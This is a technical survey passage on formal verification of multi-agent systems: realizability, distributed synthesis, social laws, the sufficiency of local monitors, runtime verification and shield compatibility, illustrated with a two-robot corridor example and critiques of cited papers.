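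Some of the faults were simple. The system was supposed to guarantee one requirement for the aircraft's output signals, but the requirement mentioned only inputs. The system has no influence over its inputs, so it could not guarantee the requirement.

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed, where the person is part of the environment. They turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct formal ones. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with a specialist in robot-assisted dressing.

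The check found a conflict between two rules for handling unclear commands. Whenever there is ambiguity or risk, the robot must confirm the command immediately. If the spoken command is incomplete, the robot must first use several modes of communication. When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot may have to confirm it before using those modes. The researchers proposed a new wording but did not report whether the revised set passed.

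This conflict arises partly because FRET ignores probabilities when it checks realizability. The requirement about incomplete commands has to hold only with a probability above 0.9, but FRET checks it as if it must always hold. It treats all ten requirements that mention a probability this way.

Other problems arose in most requirement categories. Among the 42 safety requirements, four groups were unrealizable at the first step because the requirements did not properly describe the robot's initial state. The solver ran out of time on two more groups and crashed on another. Chakraborty and colleagues also checked each category separately, so they would have missed a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

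### Several agents that see different things

These tools look for one controller, or for one agent that can cope with whatever everything else does. A team of agents can often guarantee more than its members can alone, because a designer can choose all their programs together, leaving only the outside world uncontrolled. In the corridor, A cannot guarantee a safe crossing against an arbitrary B, but a designer can program B to let A go first.

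If nothing outside the team affects the outcome, the designer can pick any trace that satisfies all the rules and have each agent carry out its own actions in that trace. Realizability for the team is then the same as joint satisfiability. The problem is harder when outside events affect the outcome and each agent sees only some of them.

Suppose robots A and B each have a lamp that only they can see, and a dispatcher may switch on either lamp, both or neither. At the first step exactly one robot must enter, and if just one lamp is on, the robot with that lamp must be the one to enter. A must enter when its lamp is on, since B's may be off, and must stay out when its lamp is off, since B's may be on. The same holds for B. Both robots therefore enter when both lamps are on, and neither enters when both are off, which breaks the rule. So no pair of programs can follow the rule, although a controller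 that saw both lamps could.

The rule becomes realizable if B can also see A's lamp. A enters when its own lamp is on, and B enters when A's lamp is off.

In this example, a program could settle the question by trying all 16 combinations of strategies, 4 for each of A's 4 choices. When rules cover unlimited stretches of time, the strategies can't all be listed. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, studied the general problem, in which several processors are connected in a given way and their joint behaviour must satisfy a temporal-logic formula for every possible input. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether suitable programs exist, even for two processors with separate inputs.

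The proof uses a formula that forces two processes to carry out a computation. Each process receives a start signal that the other cannot observe, and must then print the successive stages of the computation. The printouts must match if both processes start together, and must differ by exactly one step of the computation if one starts a stage later. Since neither process can observe when the other started, each can guarantee these conditions only by printing the true computation. The formula also requires the computation to halt, so suitable programs exist only if it does. No algorithm can decide for every computation whether it halts.

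Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, showed that the question is decidable if and only if the arrangement of processes has no "information fork". An information fork is a pair of processes, both with programs still to be found, each of which receives information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce. The two robots with private lamps form one. If B also sees A's lamp, the fork disappears, because B then knows everything A knows.

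A program can test for a fork in time proportional to n²·v, where n is the number of processes and v is the number of variables. Pipelines, in which information passes along a line of processes, have no fork. A ring of five processes that communicate in both directions has a fork, but it disappears if the designer fixes the program of one of the two processes in the fork.

Decidable does not mean practical. Even for hierarchical arrangements, Pnueli and Rosner found the problem to be nonelementary, so no fixed number of stacked exponentials limits the running time. Other restrictions also turn out not to help much:

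- If all processes must run the same program, as in a fleet of identical robots, the problem can be undecidable even without an information fork, according to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017).
- With an information fork, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, found the problem undecidable even for a part of LTL limited to reachability, in which the system must eventually get somewhere.

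Communication can make the problem easier. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) considers processes that run at their own pace and exchange all their information whenever they synchronise. The problem is decidable if the links between processes form a tree and each process has its own local specification. Solving it takes exponential time for one server whose clients do not communicate with each other. Later work showed that this version is also undecidable without the restriction to trees.

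Designers can also search without a guarantee of an answer. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes bounded synthesis, which looks for programs up to a given size and raises the limit if it finds none. It works for any arrangement and is good at finding small solutions, but the search may never end if no solution exists. Another approach is to work out what each agent needs to know. *Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses) builds the components separately and states the assumptions between them as requirements on information flow. In the lamp example, B would have to learn the state of A's lamp before choosing.

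### What this means for monitors that already exist

The undecidability result concerns the search for programs. Most questions about existing monitors are easier, at least if the rules are in LTL and the system has finitely many states:

| Question | What is already fixed | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Can all the rules hold on some trace? | the rules | yes |
| Can one agent keep its rule whatever the others do? | the rule and what the agent observes | yes |
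| Do these particular agents keep all the rules? | the rules and every agent's program | yes |
| Could some set of programs keep all the rules together? | the rules and what each agent observes | always, if there is no information fork; not in general otherwise |

A monitor specifies the rule an agent must follow but does not determine how the agent behaves. A team that has finished all its monitors may therefore still face the last question in the table if it has not yet chosen the agents' programs. Once it has chosen all but one of them, the question is decidable, because an information fork requires at least two unknown programs.

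Even with an information fork, engineers can often settle a particular case, as with the lamps. Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every set of rules. It does not prevent a monitor from reporting violations while the system runs.

### Social laws

Designers can avoid searching for a complete set of programs by restricting all the agents just enough that each can plan for itself. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) call such restrictions social laws in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. In their example, every robot keeps to the right of the path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller.

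Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each containing an action and a condition under which it is forbidden. An agent's "focal" states are those it may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, the agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The plan may react to events along the way.

This definition sets a lower standard than realizability against an arbitrary environment, because the other agents have to obey the law too. A stricter law makes their behaviour more predictable, but it also leaves each agent fewer actions of its own. The courtesy rules in the corridor go too far, since they prevent collisions but leave neither robot a way across. The following law is useful:

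- "Stay" is forbidden to a robot waiting at the west end.
- "Enter" is forbidden to a robot waiting at the east end while another waits at the west end.

Robot A must enter the corridor at the first step while B stays out. B can enter at the next step, as A leaves. If the law did not forbid A from staying, A could lawfully wait there forever, and B would have no guaranteed way across.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of an agent's states. A program can check a proposed law efficiently, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in which each clause lists a few options, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the solver must find truth values that satisfy at least one option in every clause. In the encoding, each clause is a step toward the agent's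 goal and each option is an action. The action for "x is true" works only if the law forbids the action for "x is false", so a useful law corresponds to a solution of the puzzle.

Finding a law takes only polynomial time if the agents are modular, meaning that an agent with n states consists of about log n parts, such as position and arm angle, with a few states each, and that only a few laws affect any one part. Designers need to find a law only once, before the system runs, so they can accept a slow search.

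The gap between this result and 2EXPTIME is smaller than it looks. Shoham and Tennenholtz measure difficulty by the number of states, whereas the 2EXPTIME bound for LTL is stated in terms of the length of the formula, and a short formula can describe very many states. Their agents also have simpler goals, since each only has to get from one state to another.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed traffic laws by hand for robots on an n-by-n grid, where two robots collide if they occupy the same point. Their simplest law makes every robot move constantly along one winding route through the entire grid. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a trip to a nearby point can take around n² steps.

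A more flexible law lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. The robots must be able to sense their immediate neighbours, and they must be few relative to the size of the grid. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes about t + 2n steps, so a trip of length n takes roughly three times as long. For crowded grids, another law lets a robot reach any single goal within 4n steps, again without sensors, but leaves it less freedom to combine several goals in one trip.

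These guarantees hold only if every robot obeys the law. A single robot driving the wrong way down a one-way street invalidates the proof that no robots collide. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a few disobedient agents could do.

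## Sufficiency: whether the local monitors add up to the global objective

A group in which every agent keeps its rule can still fail, because the local properties may not be sufficient for the global objective. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the local properties, E the facts about the environment and G the objective, each understood as a set of traces. Sufficiency then means:

E ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ⊆ G

In words, any trace that belongs to every set on the left must also belong to G.

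### Searching for a counterexample

To check sufficiency, a program joins the facts, the local properties and the negation of the objective into one formula, then runs the same satisfiability check that finds contradictions. Here a witness shows that the properties are insufficient, because it is a trace on which every agent satisfies its local property and the system still violates the objective. If there is no witness, the properties are sufficient. For LTL, this problem is also PSPACE-complete.

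In the corridor, take the rules under which each robot looks before it enters. The negation of the objective is that at some step both robots are inside, or A never gets across, or B never gets across. The checker could return either of these traces:

- Both robots wait, then both are inside, then both are across. They have collided.
- Both robots wait forever.

A checker that stops at the first counterexample may report the standstill but not the collision. Engineers learn more by running the check separately for each part of the objective.

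The pair of rules that keeps B out until A has crossed passes the check, but the proof relies on each robot crossing only once. If the engineers left that fact out, the checker would report a trace in which A goes back in and meets B. A missing fact can hide a real conflict in a check for joint satisfiability, but here it produces a false counterexample, which engineers can recognise by reading the trace. A false assumption about the environment is more dangerous because it can remove a real counterexample.

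Sufficient rules may be stricter than the objective. If B goes first and A follows, the robots achieve the objective even though B has broken its rule. A local alarm therefore doesn't prove that the group has failed.

### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

A contradictory set of rules passes the test automatically. If each robot must stay out until the other is across, yet both must get across, no trace satisfies all the rules, so none satisfies them while violating the objective. The rules equally imply that the robots collide. Engineers should therefore first test whether some trace satisfies all the rules. If the rules pass both tests, that trace also satisfies the objective, so engineers don't need to check separately that the objective is attainable.

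The courtesy rules are sufficient for the safety part of the objective because they keep both robots waiting forever, and robots that don't move can't collide. Only the check against the liveness part shows that the rules are inadequate.

Sufficiency can also mislead engineers about timing, because the first alarm may come after the global objective has been violated. Suppose A's rule is that if both robots are ever inside the corridor together, A's horn must sound at the next step, and B's rule is that no horn ever sounds. The rules are jointly satisfiable, and they are sufficient for "never both inside" because every trace with a collision breaks one of them. Yet neither rule requires a robot to stay out of the corridor. The first alarm comes one step after the collision, when the horn either sounds, which breaks B's rule, or stays silent, which breaks A's.

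Real-time consistency closes this gap, because any finite trace that has broken no rule can then continue without breaking one. If the rules are also sufficient, that continuation satisfies the objective. So if no local monitor has raised an alarm, the group has not violated the objective's safety part and can still meet the objective.

### Assertions in embedded software

Programmers faced the same question before multi-agent systems became common. An executable assertion is a line of code that checks whether a variable has an acceptable value and raises an alarm if it doesn't. *On Systematic Design of Globally Consistent Executable Assertions in Embedded Software* (Jhumka, Hiller and colleagues, 2002) examines whether assertions in separate modules add up to a global assertion on the system's output.

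Let S₁ be the set of values that an earlier assertion accepts, S₂ the set that a later one accepts, and F the function that the code between them computes. F(S₁) is the set of results that F produces from the values in S₁. Jhumka and colleagues define three grades:

- The assertions are consistent if F(S₁) = S₂.
- They are inconsistent if F(S₁) and S₂ have no value in common.
- They are partially consistent in all other cases.

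One example is a function that multiplies a whole number, "param", by five. The local assertion requires param to be above 0, and the global assertion requires the result to be above 25. The numbers from 1 to 5 pass the local check but fail the global one, so the program detects the error late and may have corrupted other data by then.

We can repair the check by working backwards from the global assertion. The result is 5 × param and must exceed 25, so param must exceed 5. The check param > 5 is right, but it fails the definition of consistency. Whole numbers above 5 produce 30, 35, 40 and so on, while the global assertion also accepts 26, 27 and 28. F(S₁) is only part of S₂, so the assertions are only "partially consistent". The paper calls an earlier check of this kind "more restrictive" and associates it with false alarms. This check causes no false alarms, because it rejects only numbers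 whose result would be 25 or less.

Equality combines two requirements that engineers should keep apart, and it states the second one wrongly:

| Aim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No missed errors | every value that the first check accepts leads to a result that the second accepts, so F(S₁) ⊆ S₂ |
| No false alarms | every value that leads to a result that the second check accepts is one that the first accepts |

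Safety requires only the condition in the first row, which is sufficiency in a small setting. The check "param above 5" meets both conditions. Jhumka and colleagues prove that their derived assertions are "consistent" with the global one, but their proof establishes only the inclusion required for safety.

They also claim that designing such assertions is NP-complete, where the problem is to decide whether any consistent set of local assertions exists for a given program and global property. For this problem to be in NP, a program must be able to check a proposed set in polynomial time, which the proof assumes without showing. If the local assertion is a logical expression over true-or-false variables and the global assertion rejects everything, the two are consistent exactly when no assignment of truth values satisfies the expression, and no known method decides that quickly in every case.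 If the code contains loops and unbounded numbers, the check is undecidable in general. The proof therefore does not establish that the problem is in NP, though there is still good reason to expect it to be difficult.

Jhumka and colleagues propose a method with two passes. The first uses abstract interpretation, which works forwards through the code with ranges of values instead of single values. At each assertion, it compares the range that can occur there with the range the assertion accepts. If the ranges don't match, the second pass works backwards from the global assertion, as in the example above. It replaces each variable with the expression that computes it until only the module's inputs remain. The resulting check on those inputs becomes the required check on the preceding module's outputs, and the process repeats back to the first module. To handle loops, the method needs a limit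 on the number of iterations, a timeout or help from the programmer.

The method was tested on software that stops aircraft on short runways. One of the software's six modules compares the desired brake pressure with the measured pressure and computes a valve setting. The desired pressure had to lie between 192 and 3,200, the measured pressure between 0 and 3,200, and the valve setting between 32 and 3,200, with further limits on how fast each could change. The first analysis showed that inputs satisfying their own checks could still produce a valve setting that failed the output check.

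The second pass replaced the two input checks with one check on the difference between the pressures. A measured pressure can be plausible by itself but implausible next to the desired pressure, which explains why, in an earlier experiment, an error in the measured pressure got past its own check and only the check on the valve setting caught it. A mismatch can also mean that the code is wrong, but Jhumka and colleagues assumed that the code was correct. They worked through only this part of the system and did not test the new check in operation. Their method also ignores timing.

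### Splitting a global rule into local ones

The backward pass derives local checks from a global one, so the local checks are sufficient by construction. Companies that work together also need to derive local checks from global rules, because each hides part of its work from the others. *Verifying Compliance in Process Choreographies* (Fdhila, Knuplesch and colleagues, 2021) studies business processes that several organisations run separately and connect through messages. In the paper's example, a middleman arranges the transport of an aircraft part. A global rule requires the carrier to carry out a safety check after the middleman gets permission from the authorities. Both tasks are private, so neither company can see whether the rule holds.

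Their solution uses a message that both companies see, the transport order. It splits the rule into two local assertions:

- For the middleman, every permission is followed by a transport order.
- For the carrier, every transport order is followed by a safety check.

If both hold, any permission at time a is followed by an order at some later time b, and that order is followed by a safety check at some later time c. Since a < b < c, the safety check follows the permission. We assume here that the carrier receives every order the middleman sends. Longer chains work the same way, so a rule can connect two companies that never contact each other, as long as a third exchanges messages with both.

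Prohibitions need a different pattern. Suppose that every task A comes after some message B, and that task C never happens after a message B. Then C never happens after A, because any such C would also come after the B that preceded A.

Fdhila and colleagues call the split "lossless", meaning that the assertions together guarantee the global rule. The rule can still hold when an assertion fails. Suppose the middleman gets permission, and the carrier then does its safety check before the order arrives. If the carrier does not check again after the order arrives, it breaks its assertion, but the global rule holds because a safety check followed the permission. The companies need no extra communication about the rule while all the assertions hold. When one fails, they have to share information to find out whether the rule has failed too.

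Some rules cannot be split into local checks using only the existing messages. In another example, the supplier prepares the transport and the carrier must do a safety check afterwards. The only relevant message between them, the waybill, comes after both tasks, so neither company can tell which task came first. The companies have to add a message. This message enforces the rule if the carrier waits for it before starting the safety check; otherwise, the companies can only use it to detect violations after they happen.

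Simultaneous entry to the corridor has the same structure, because neither robot can observe anything between the two choices. The rule that B stays out until A is across works because B can see A arrive before B moves.

### Rules that no single agent can see in full

One shortcut is to give every agent the global rule and let each one check it against what it sees. *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) states a theorem supporting this approach for agents that share a memory. Each agent can read and write only a slice of the memory, and the slices together cover all of it. According to the theorem, if every agent finds that a safety property holds in its own slice, the property holds for the whole system.

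The claim as stated is false for properties that span several slices. If robot A's slice contains only A's position and robot B's contains only B's, neither robot can evaluate "A and B are never both inside" from its own slice. If each treats the position it can't see as "not inside", both will find that the property holds even while they collide.

The proof in the paper's appendix contains the missing condition. It chooses one agent whose slice includes something that changed on the way to the violation, then relies on the property mentioning only facts in that slice. With this condition the theorem is sound but much weaker, showing only that an agent that sees everything a rule mentions can check the rule. Engineers can still use it for a global rule that is a list of smaller rules, each fitting within some agent's slice.

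The theorem also assumes that every relevant update eventually reaches every agent concerned, in the right order, and that the property doesn't use the "next" operator. "Next" is excluded because an agent's view can lag behind the shared memory, so its steps don't line up with the system's. This rules out the requirement that one robot not be inside one step after the other robot was.

The paper's argument that the shared memory always stays consistent has a similar gap. According to the argument, a consistent memory remains consistent after an update that is valid by itself. But suppose each robot records its entry after checking a view in which the corridor is still empty. Both updates pass, and the memory then shows both robots inside.

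Zaichyk also simulated a search-and-rescue mission with 250 scripted agents, which processed 11,325 updates and accepted no invalid ones. But the scripts never produced an invalid update, so the simulation tested rejection only on three invalid updates that Zaichyk inserted. It did not test the theorem about safety properties.

If each agent sees only its own facts, sufficient rules exist, but they are restrictive. Suppose A's rule allows A to be in the corridor at step 10 on some trace, and B's rule allows the same for B. Neither rule can depend on the other robot's position, so a trace that combines the two satisfies both rules and contains a collision. For every step, the rules must therefore keep either A or B out of the corridor on every trace, which in effect imposes a timetable. Robots don't need a timetable if they can see each other, or if contracts let them rely on stated promises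 about each other's behaviour.

Probabilities weaken the guarantee further. Suppose ten local rules are sufficient for the objective and each fails with a probability of at most 1%. The objective fails only if at least one rule fails, so its probability of failure is at most the sum, 10%. Without further information, engineers can guarantee only 90% for the group, even though every agent reaches 99%. Zaichyk's probabilistic version of the theorem gives the system the same percentage as the agents, which again works only if one agent observes everything the property refers to.

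Harm composed of individually harmless parts can be invisible to every local view.

### What monitors can decide while the system runs

A proof of sufficiency covers complete traces, but a monitor observes only a finite beginning of a trace. Even a monitor that observes every fact may never reach a verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites a test of 97 formulas from a collection of common specification patterns. For 43 of them, the monitor's verdict is "undecided" on every finite trace. A typical example is "every request eventually gets a response". No finite trace can violate this liveness property, and none can satisfy it permanently, because another request may still arrive.

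Whether a monitor can reach a verdict can also depend on what has happened so far. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the formula "p holds at the next step, or p holds again and again forever". If p holds at the second step, the monitor can report "satisfied" at once. If it doesn't, the formula is satisfied only if p holds again and again forever, which no finite trace can confirm or rule out.

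Engineers can test a formula for such problems in advance by checking whether it is monitorable, meaning that a definite verdict remains possible after every finite trace. According to *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, deciding this for LTL is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and a known method uses exponential memory. These results apply to a single monitor that observes everything.

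Monitors with partial views have to communicate. In Bauer and Falcone's method, they do this by exchanging rewritten versions of a global formula. At each step, a monitor replaces the facts it can observe with "true" or "false", simplifies the formula and keeps the part that is still undecided. If a fact belongs to another component, the monitor records a requirement that the fact held one step ago and sends the formula to a component that can check it.

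Suppose components A, B and C can each see one fact, called a, b and c, and the global formula is that all three eventually hold at the same time. They all hold at step 1 and at no other step. The verdict emerges as follows:

1. At step 1, C sees that c holds. It sends A the formula "a and b held one step ago, or all three still have to hold together later".
2. At step 2, A remembers that a held at step 1. It removes a from the formula and sends the rest to B.
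3. At step 3, B remembers that b held at step 1 and reports "satisfied".

The verdict comes two steps late. Bauer and Falcone proved that, with n components, the monitors report only verdicts that a central monitor using the same rewriting would also report, and that they reach each of its verdicts at most n steps later. Each monitor has to store only the last n events. The proofs assume that the components share a clock and that messages always arrive by the next step.

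Whether this saves communication depends on how often the facts change and on what a central monitor would need to receive. The table shows averages over 1,000 formulas in which one event must follow another, in a system with three components. "Chance" is the probability that a fact is true at a given step.

| What components send to the central monitor | Chance | Messages, central | Messages, decentralised |
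|---|---|---|---|
| every reading | 50% | 1,909 | 386 |
| changes only | 50% | 928 | 358 |
| changes only | 10% | 367 | 382 |
| changes only | 1% | 13 | 105 |

When events are rare, the decentralised monitors send eight times as many messages as a central system would need. This weakens the case for the method in Bauer and Falcone's example of a seat-belt warning, since passengers don't sit down or buckle up often. The comparison also leaves out message size, although a decentralised message contains a formula and a central one contains only readings.

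Some objectives are easier to check from a partial view than others. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a logic for rules that count an agent's neighbours, such as "at all times, at least one other agent can sense this agent or communicate with it". At any given moment, an agent can confirm that this requirement is met once it knows of one such neighbour, but to establish that it is not met, the agent has to rule out every other agent. The paper gives conditions under which an agent can decide whether such rules hold from local information.

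Monitors without a shared clock may disagree. If one monitor receives no messages from another, it can't distinguish a crash from a delay, so it may have to give a verdict based on incomplete information. One attempted remedy is a four-verdict logic that splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025) note in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* that, according to earlier research, even four verdicts cannot guarantee agreement among such monitors for every LTL formula.

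### Monitors that trade information

Catta and colleagues consider a smart home with three monitors. The first observes the coffee machine, gas valve and oven in the kitchen. The second uses motion sensors to tell whether the tenants are at home, asleep or in the bathroom. The third observes the washing machine and detects whether it is daytime. One safety rule is that the gas valve must never be open while the tenants sleep. The kitchen monitor observes the valve and the motion monitor observes the tenants, so neither can check the rule alone.

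An ordinary monitor treats any fact it can't observe as false, so it can miss violations and report false ones. The kitchen monitor never reports an open valve at night, because it can't observe whether anyone is asleep and so treats "asleep" as false. The motion monitor checks that the coffee machine is on whenever the tenants are awake and in the bathroom, but it can't observe the machine, so it reports a violation even when the machine is on.

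The first improvement is to treat such facts as unknown. This requires six verdicts:

- satisfied;
- violated;
- impossible to decide with the available information;
- possibly satisfied, but certainly not violated;
- possibly violated, but certainly not satisfied;
- still open in every respect.

Adding more verdicts prevents false claims but doesn't supply the missing facts. Catta and colleagues therefore let each monitor trade the value of one of its facts for the value of another monitor's fact, up to a fixed number of trades. A central program collects the requests and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all possible courses of events, to look for a series of trades that satisfies every request. If there is none, the monitors request other facts. The agreed exchange lasts for a set number of events, after which monitors that still lack a verdict can request new trades.

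The test covered six rules on three short traces, giving 18 verdicts. Measured against the complete traces, the ordinary monitors raised three false alarms and missed four violations, including a gas valve that was open while the tenants slept. With trading, all 18 verdicts were correct.

Catta and colleagues also generated 10,000 random LTL formulas. Monitors had enough information to reach a defined verdict on 5,760 of them without trading facts, and on 9,020 with trading. The researchers proved that whenever a trading monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor that saw the full trace would report the same. However, a trading monitor may miss a verdict that the full trace would support. The results don't include the number of messages that the trades required, although the reason for trading facts instead of sharing them all is to reduce communication.

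## Monitors that intervene: whether their corrections are compatible

Monitors that only report can disagree without interfering with each other. Shields change what an agent does, so two shields on the same agent must always permit at least one action in common. Each shield may be correct for its own rule, yet together they may leave the agent no permitted action. Doing nothing doesn't avoid this, because staying put is also an action that a shield may forbid.

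### When two shields leave no permitted action

Let Aᵢ(s) be the set of actions that shield i permits in situation s. Shields 1 to n are compatible if

A₁(s) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(s) ≠ ∅

in every situation s that the system can reach from the start through actions that all the shields permit.

Take the version of the corridor in which robot A sees robot B's choice before making its own. One shield on A prevents collisions, and another ensures that A is inside within three steps. Two teams built them, and each solved the safety game only for its own rule. While both robots wait, the shields permit A the following actions:

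| Steps left | B's choice | Collision shield | Deadline shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two or three | stay | stay, enter | stay, enter | stay, enter |
| two or three | enter | stay | stay, enter | stay |
| one | stay | stay, enter | enter | enter |
| one | enter | stay | enter | nothing |

Suppose A has two steps left and B stays. Both shields permit A to stay too. If A does, it has one step left, and B may now enter. The collision shield then permits A only to stay, while the deadline shield permits it only to enter.

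A can guarantee both rules together, so the problem comes from computing the two safe regions separately. Solving the game for both rules at once removes from the safe region the situation in which both robots wait with one step left. The resulting shield forces A to enter if it has two steps left and B stays, although neither of the original shields blocks A from staying there. To establish compatibility, engineers therefore have to recompute the safe region for the combined rules, because comparing the actions permitted in the current situation isn't enough.

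A combined shield permits at most what the separate shields all permit. Pandya and Wakankar (2020) show in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* that if one requirement implies another, the most permissive supervisor for the weaker requirement permits everything that the one for the stronger requirement does. A supervisor here is a machine that permits at least one output for every input. Their result applies to combined shields because keeping both rules implies keeping each. In the corridor, the combined shield permits less than what both separate shields permit.

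### Building a shield that interferes as little as possible

The idea of computing a shield automatically from a safety property goes back to Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*. Their shield sits between a controller and the equipment, reads the controller's inputs and outputs, and corrects a bad output in the same step. One example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

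- The two roads never have green lights at once.
- If an emergency vehicle approaches, both lights are red.
- Green never passes directly from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, which means that the shield changes an output only when it must. Their method works as follows:

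1. Combine the rules into one automaton and solve its safety game, which gives the states from which the rules can still be kept.
2. Pass the controller's output through unchanged as long as it leads to one of these states.
3. Otherwise, replace it with an output that does. Nothing shows which correct output the controller should have given, so the shield keeps track of every state that a correct output could have led to, and narrows the list as later outputs arrive.
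4. Let the shield's output differ from the controller's for at most k steps in a row. If another error occurs during this recovery period, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes.

The program first tries k = 1 and raises k if no such shield exists. For the crossing, it built a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. The researchers attached the shield to a controller with two planted bugs. When the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, the shield turned both lights red for one step. When an emergency vehicle approached and the controller turned only the highway red, the shield turned the farm road red as well.

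Larger combinations of rules are harder. For a circuit that allots a chip's shared data connection, one set of three rules took 0.1 seconds, another took 65 seconds, and a third did not finish within an hour. Neither did two of the three sets of four rules. The proven limit on running time grows exponentially with the size of the combined automaton, whose number of states is the product of the separate rules' state counts.

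A rule can be realizable and still have no shield of this kind for any k. Bloem and colleagues' example is essentially a rule that the controller must choose one of two modes at the start and keep to it forever. If the controller's first output is invalid, the shield has to pick a mode. The controller may then output the other mode at every later step, and the shield must override it forever because of a single error.

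"As little as possible" also has several meanings. Pandya and Wakankar compare the limit of k steps with an earlier design that makes the smallest change at each step and copes better with bursts of errors. They add a version that minimises the total change over the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. All of these criteria measure how far the shield departs from the proposed outputs, not whether the corrected system still achieves its objective.

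### Choosing which agent to correct

If both robots try to enter the corridor, correcting either one prevents the collision. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) lets designers control which robot is corrected. One central shield reads every agent's proposed action and may change any of them. The designer assigns a cost to each possible correction. The cost can be the number of agents corrected, or it can be higher for correcting some agents than others, which gives those agents priority.

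The shield then minimises the worst-case total cost of a period of corrections, assuming that no run of errors lasts longer than b steps. Safety does not depend on this assumption, because the program chooses only among corrections that keep the system safe. It computes these corrections before the system runs and accounts for their later consequences. Bharadwaj and colleagues contrast this with an earlier tool that looked only one step ahead and could therefore cause deadlocks.

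If a shield always corrects the agent whose correction is penalized least, that agent might never finish its task. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also define a fair shield. If this shield can choose infinitely many times between correcting a given agent and correcting others, it must leave that agent alone on infinitely many of those occasions. This stops the shield from correcting the same agent forever when it has an alternative, but does not limit how long an agent may have to wait to be left alone.

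They tested cost-minimising shields on two agents that share a charging station on a grid, and on three simulated warehouse drones. The drones had to keep their distance, enter a row of shelves one at a time, take turns at the charging and drop-off points, and never run out of power elsewhere. The program first computed all the safe corrections and then the cheapest ones:

| System | b | Game states | Time for safe corrections | Time for cheapest corrections |
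|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents on a grid | 2 | 887 | 245 s | 67 s |
| Two agents on a grid | 5 | 3,456 | 245 s | 830 s |
| Three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 s | 3,019 s |
| Three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 s | 9,822 s |

With b = 5, computing the drones' shield took almost four hours in total. That is acceptable for a one-time calculation, but less so if the rules or the number of drones change often. The shield also needs every agent's proposed action before any agent can act.

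### Chaining monitors

Engineers who add a rule to a working system would rather add another monitor than rebuild the existing one. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, study when separate monitors give the same result as one combined monitor. Their enforcers hold events back and release the longest prefix of the sequence that satisfies the property, but do not replace events.

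Suppose one enforcer releases parts from a machine only in even numbers, and another releases them only in multiples of three. They are chained so that the "even" enforcer feeds the "three" enforcer. When four parts have arrived, the "even" enforcer passes on all four, and the "three" enforcer releases three of them. Three is odd, which breaks the first rule. A combined enforcer would wait for six parts.

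Pinisetty and colleagues proved that a chain is equivalent to a combined enforcer if its first property is a safety property. Chains of two safety properties therefore work in either order. Enforcers can also run side by side on the same input. If the system releases a longer sequence only when both enforcers produce the same one, the result matches the combined enforcer for every property that a finite automaton can recognise. In the parts example, the two enforcers first agree on a non-empty sequence at six parts.

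These results don't carry over to shields, because a shield for a moving robot or a traffic light has to produce an output at every step. An enforcer can always hold everything back, so two enforcers always have at least one action in common. For a safety property, holding everything back can also mean a permanent halt. If the next event would break the rule, every longer sequence would break it too, so the enforcer never releases anything again.

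When a chain of shields replaces actions, by contrast, the order of the shields ranks the rules, whether or not anyone intended it. In the last row of the corridor table, the collision shield changes "enter" to "stay". If the deadline shield comes next, it changes "stay" back to "enter", and the robots collide. In the opposite order, A stays and misses its deadline.

### Continuous movement and limited actuators

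Robots control quantities such as speed and force, so their monitors can't list every action. Many use control barrier functions instead. A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive in the safe region and zero at its boundary. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance in metres to the edge of a danger zone and α is 1 per second. Two metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. Half a metre away, it may approach at up to 0.5, and at the edge it may not approach at all. A safety filter picks the control input closest to the one requested among those that satisfy the condition.

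For the systems that Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) study in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, each barrier function gives a condition on the control input u of the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where cᵢ and dᵢ depend on the current state. The conditions are compatible in that state if one u satisfies them all. An exact test is whether, for all non-negative weights λᵢ:

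if Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0, then Σ λᵢcᵢ ≥ 0.

Suppose one condition requires the acceleration u to be at least 2 and another requires it to be at most 1. As inequalities, these are −2 + u ≥ 0 and 1 − u ≥ 0. Adding them with both weights equal to 1 cancels u and leaves −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so the conditions conflict.

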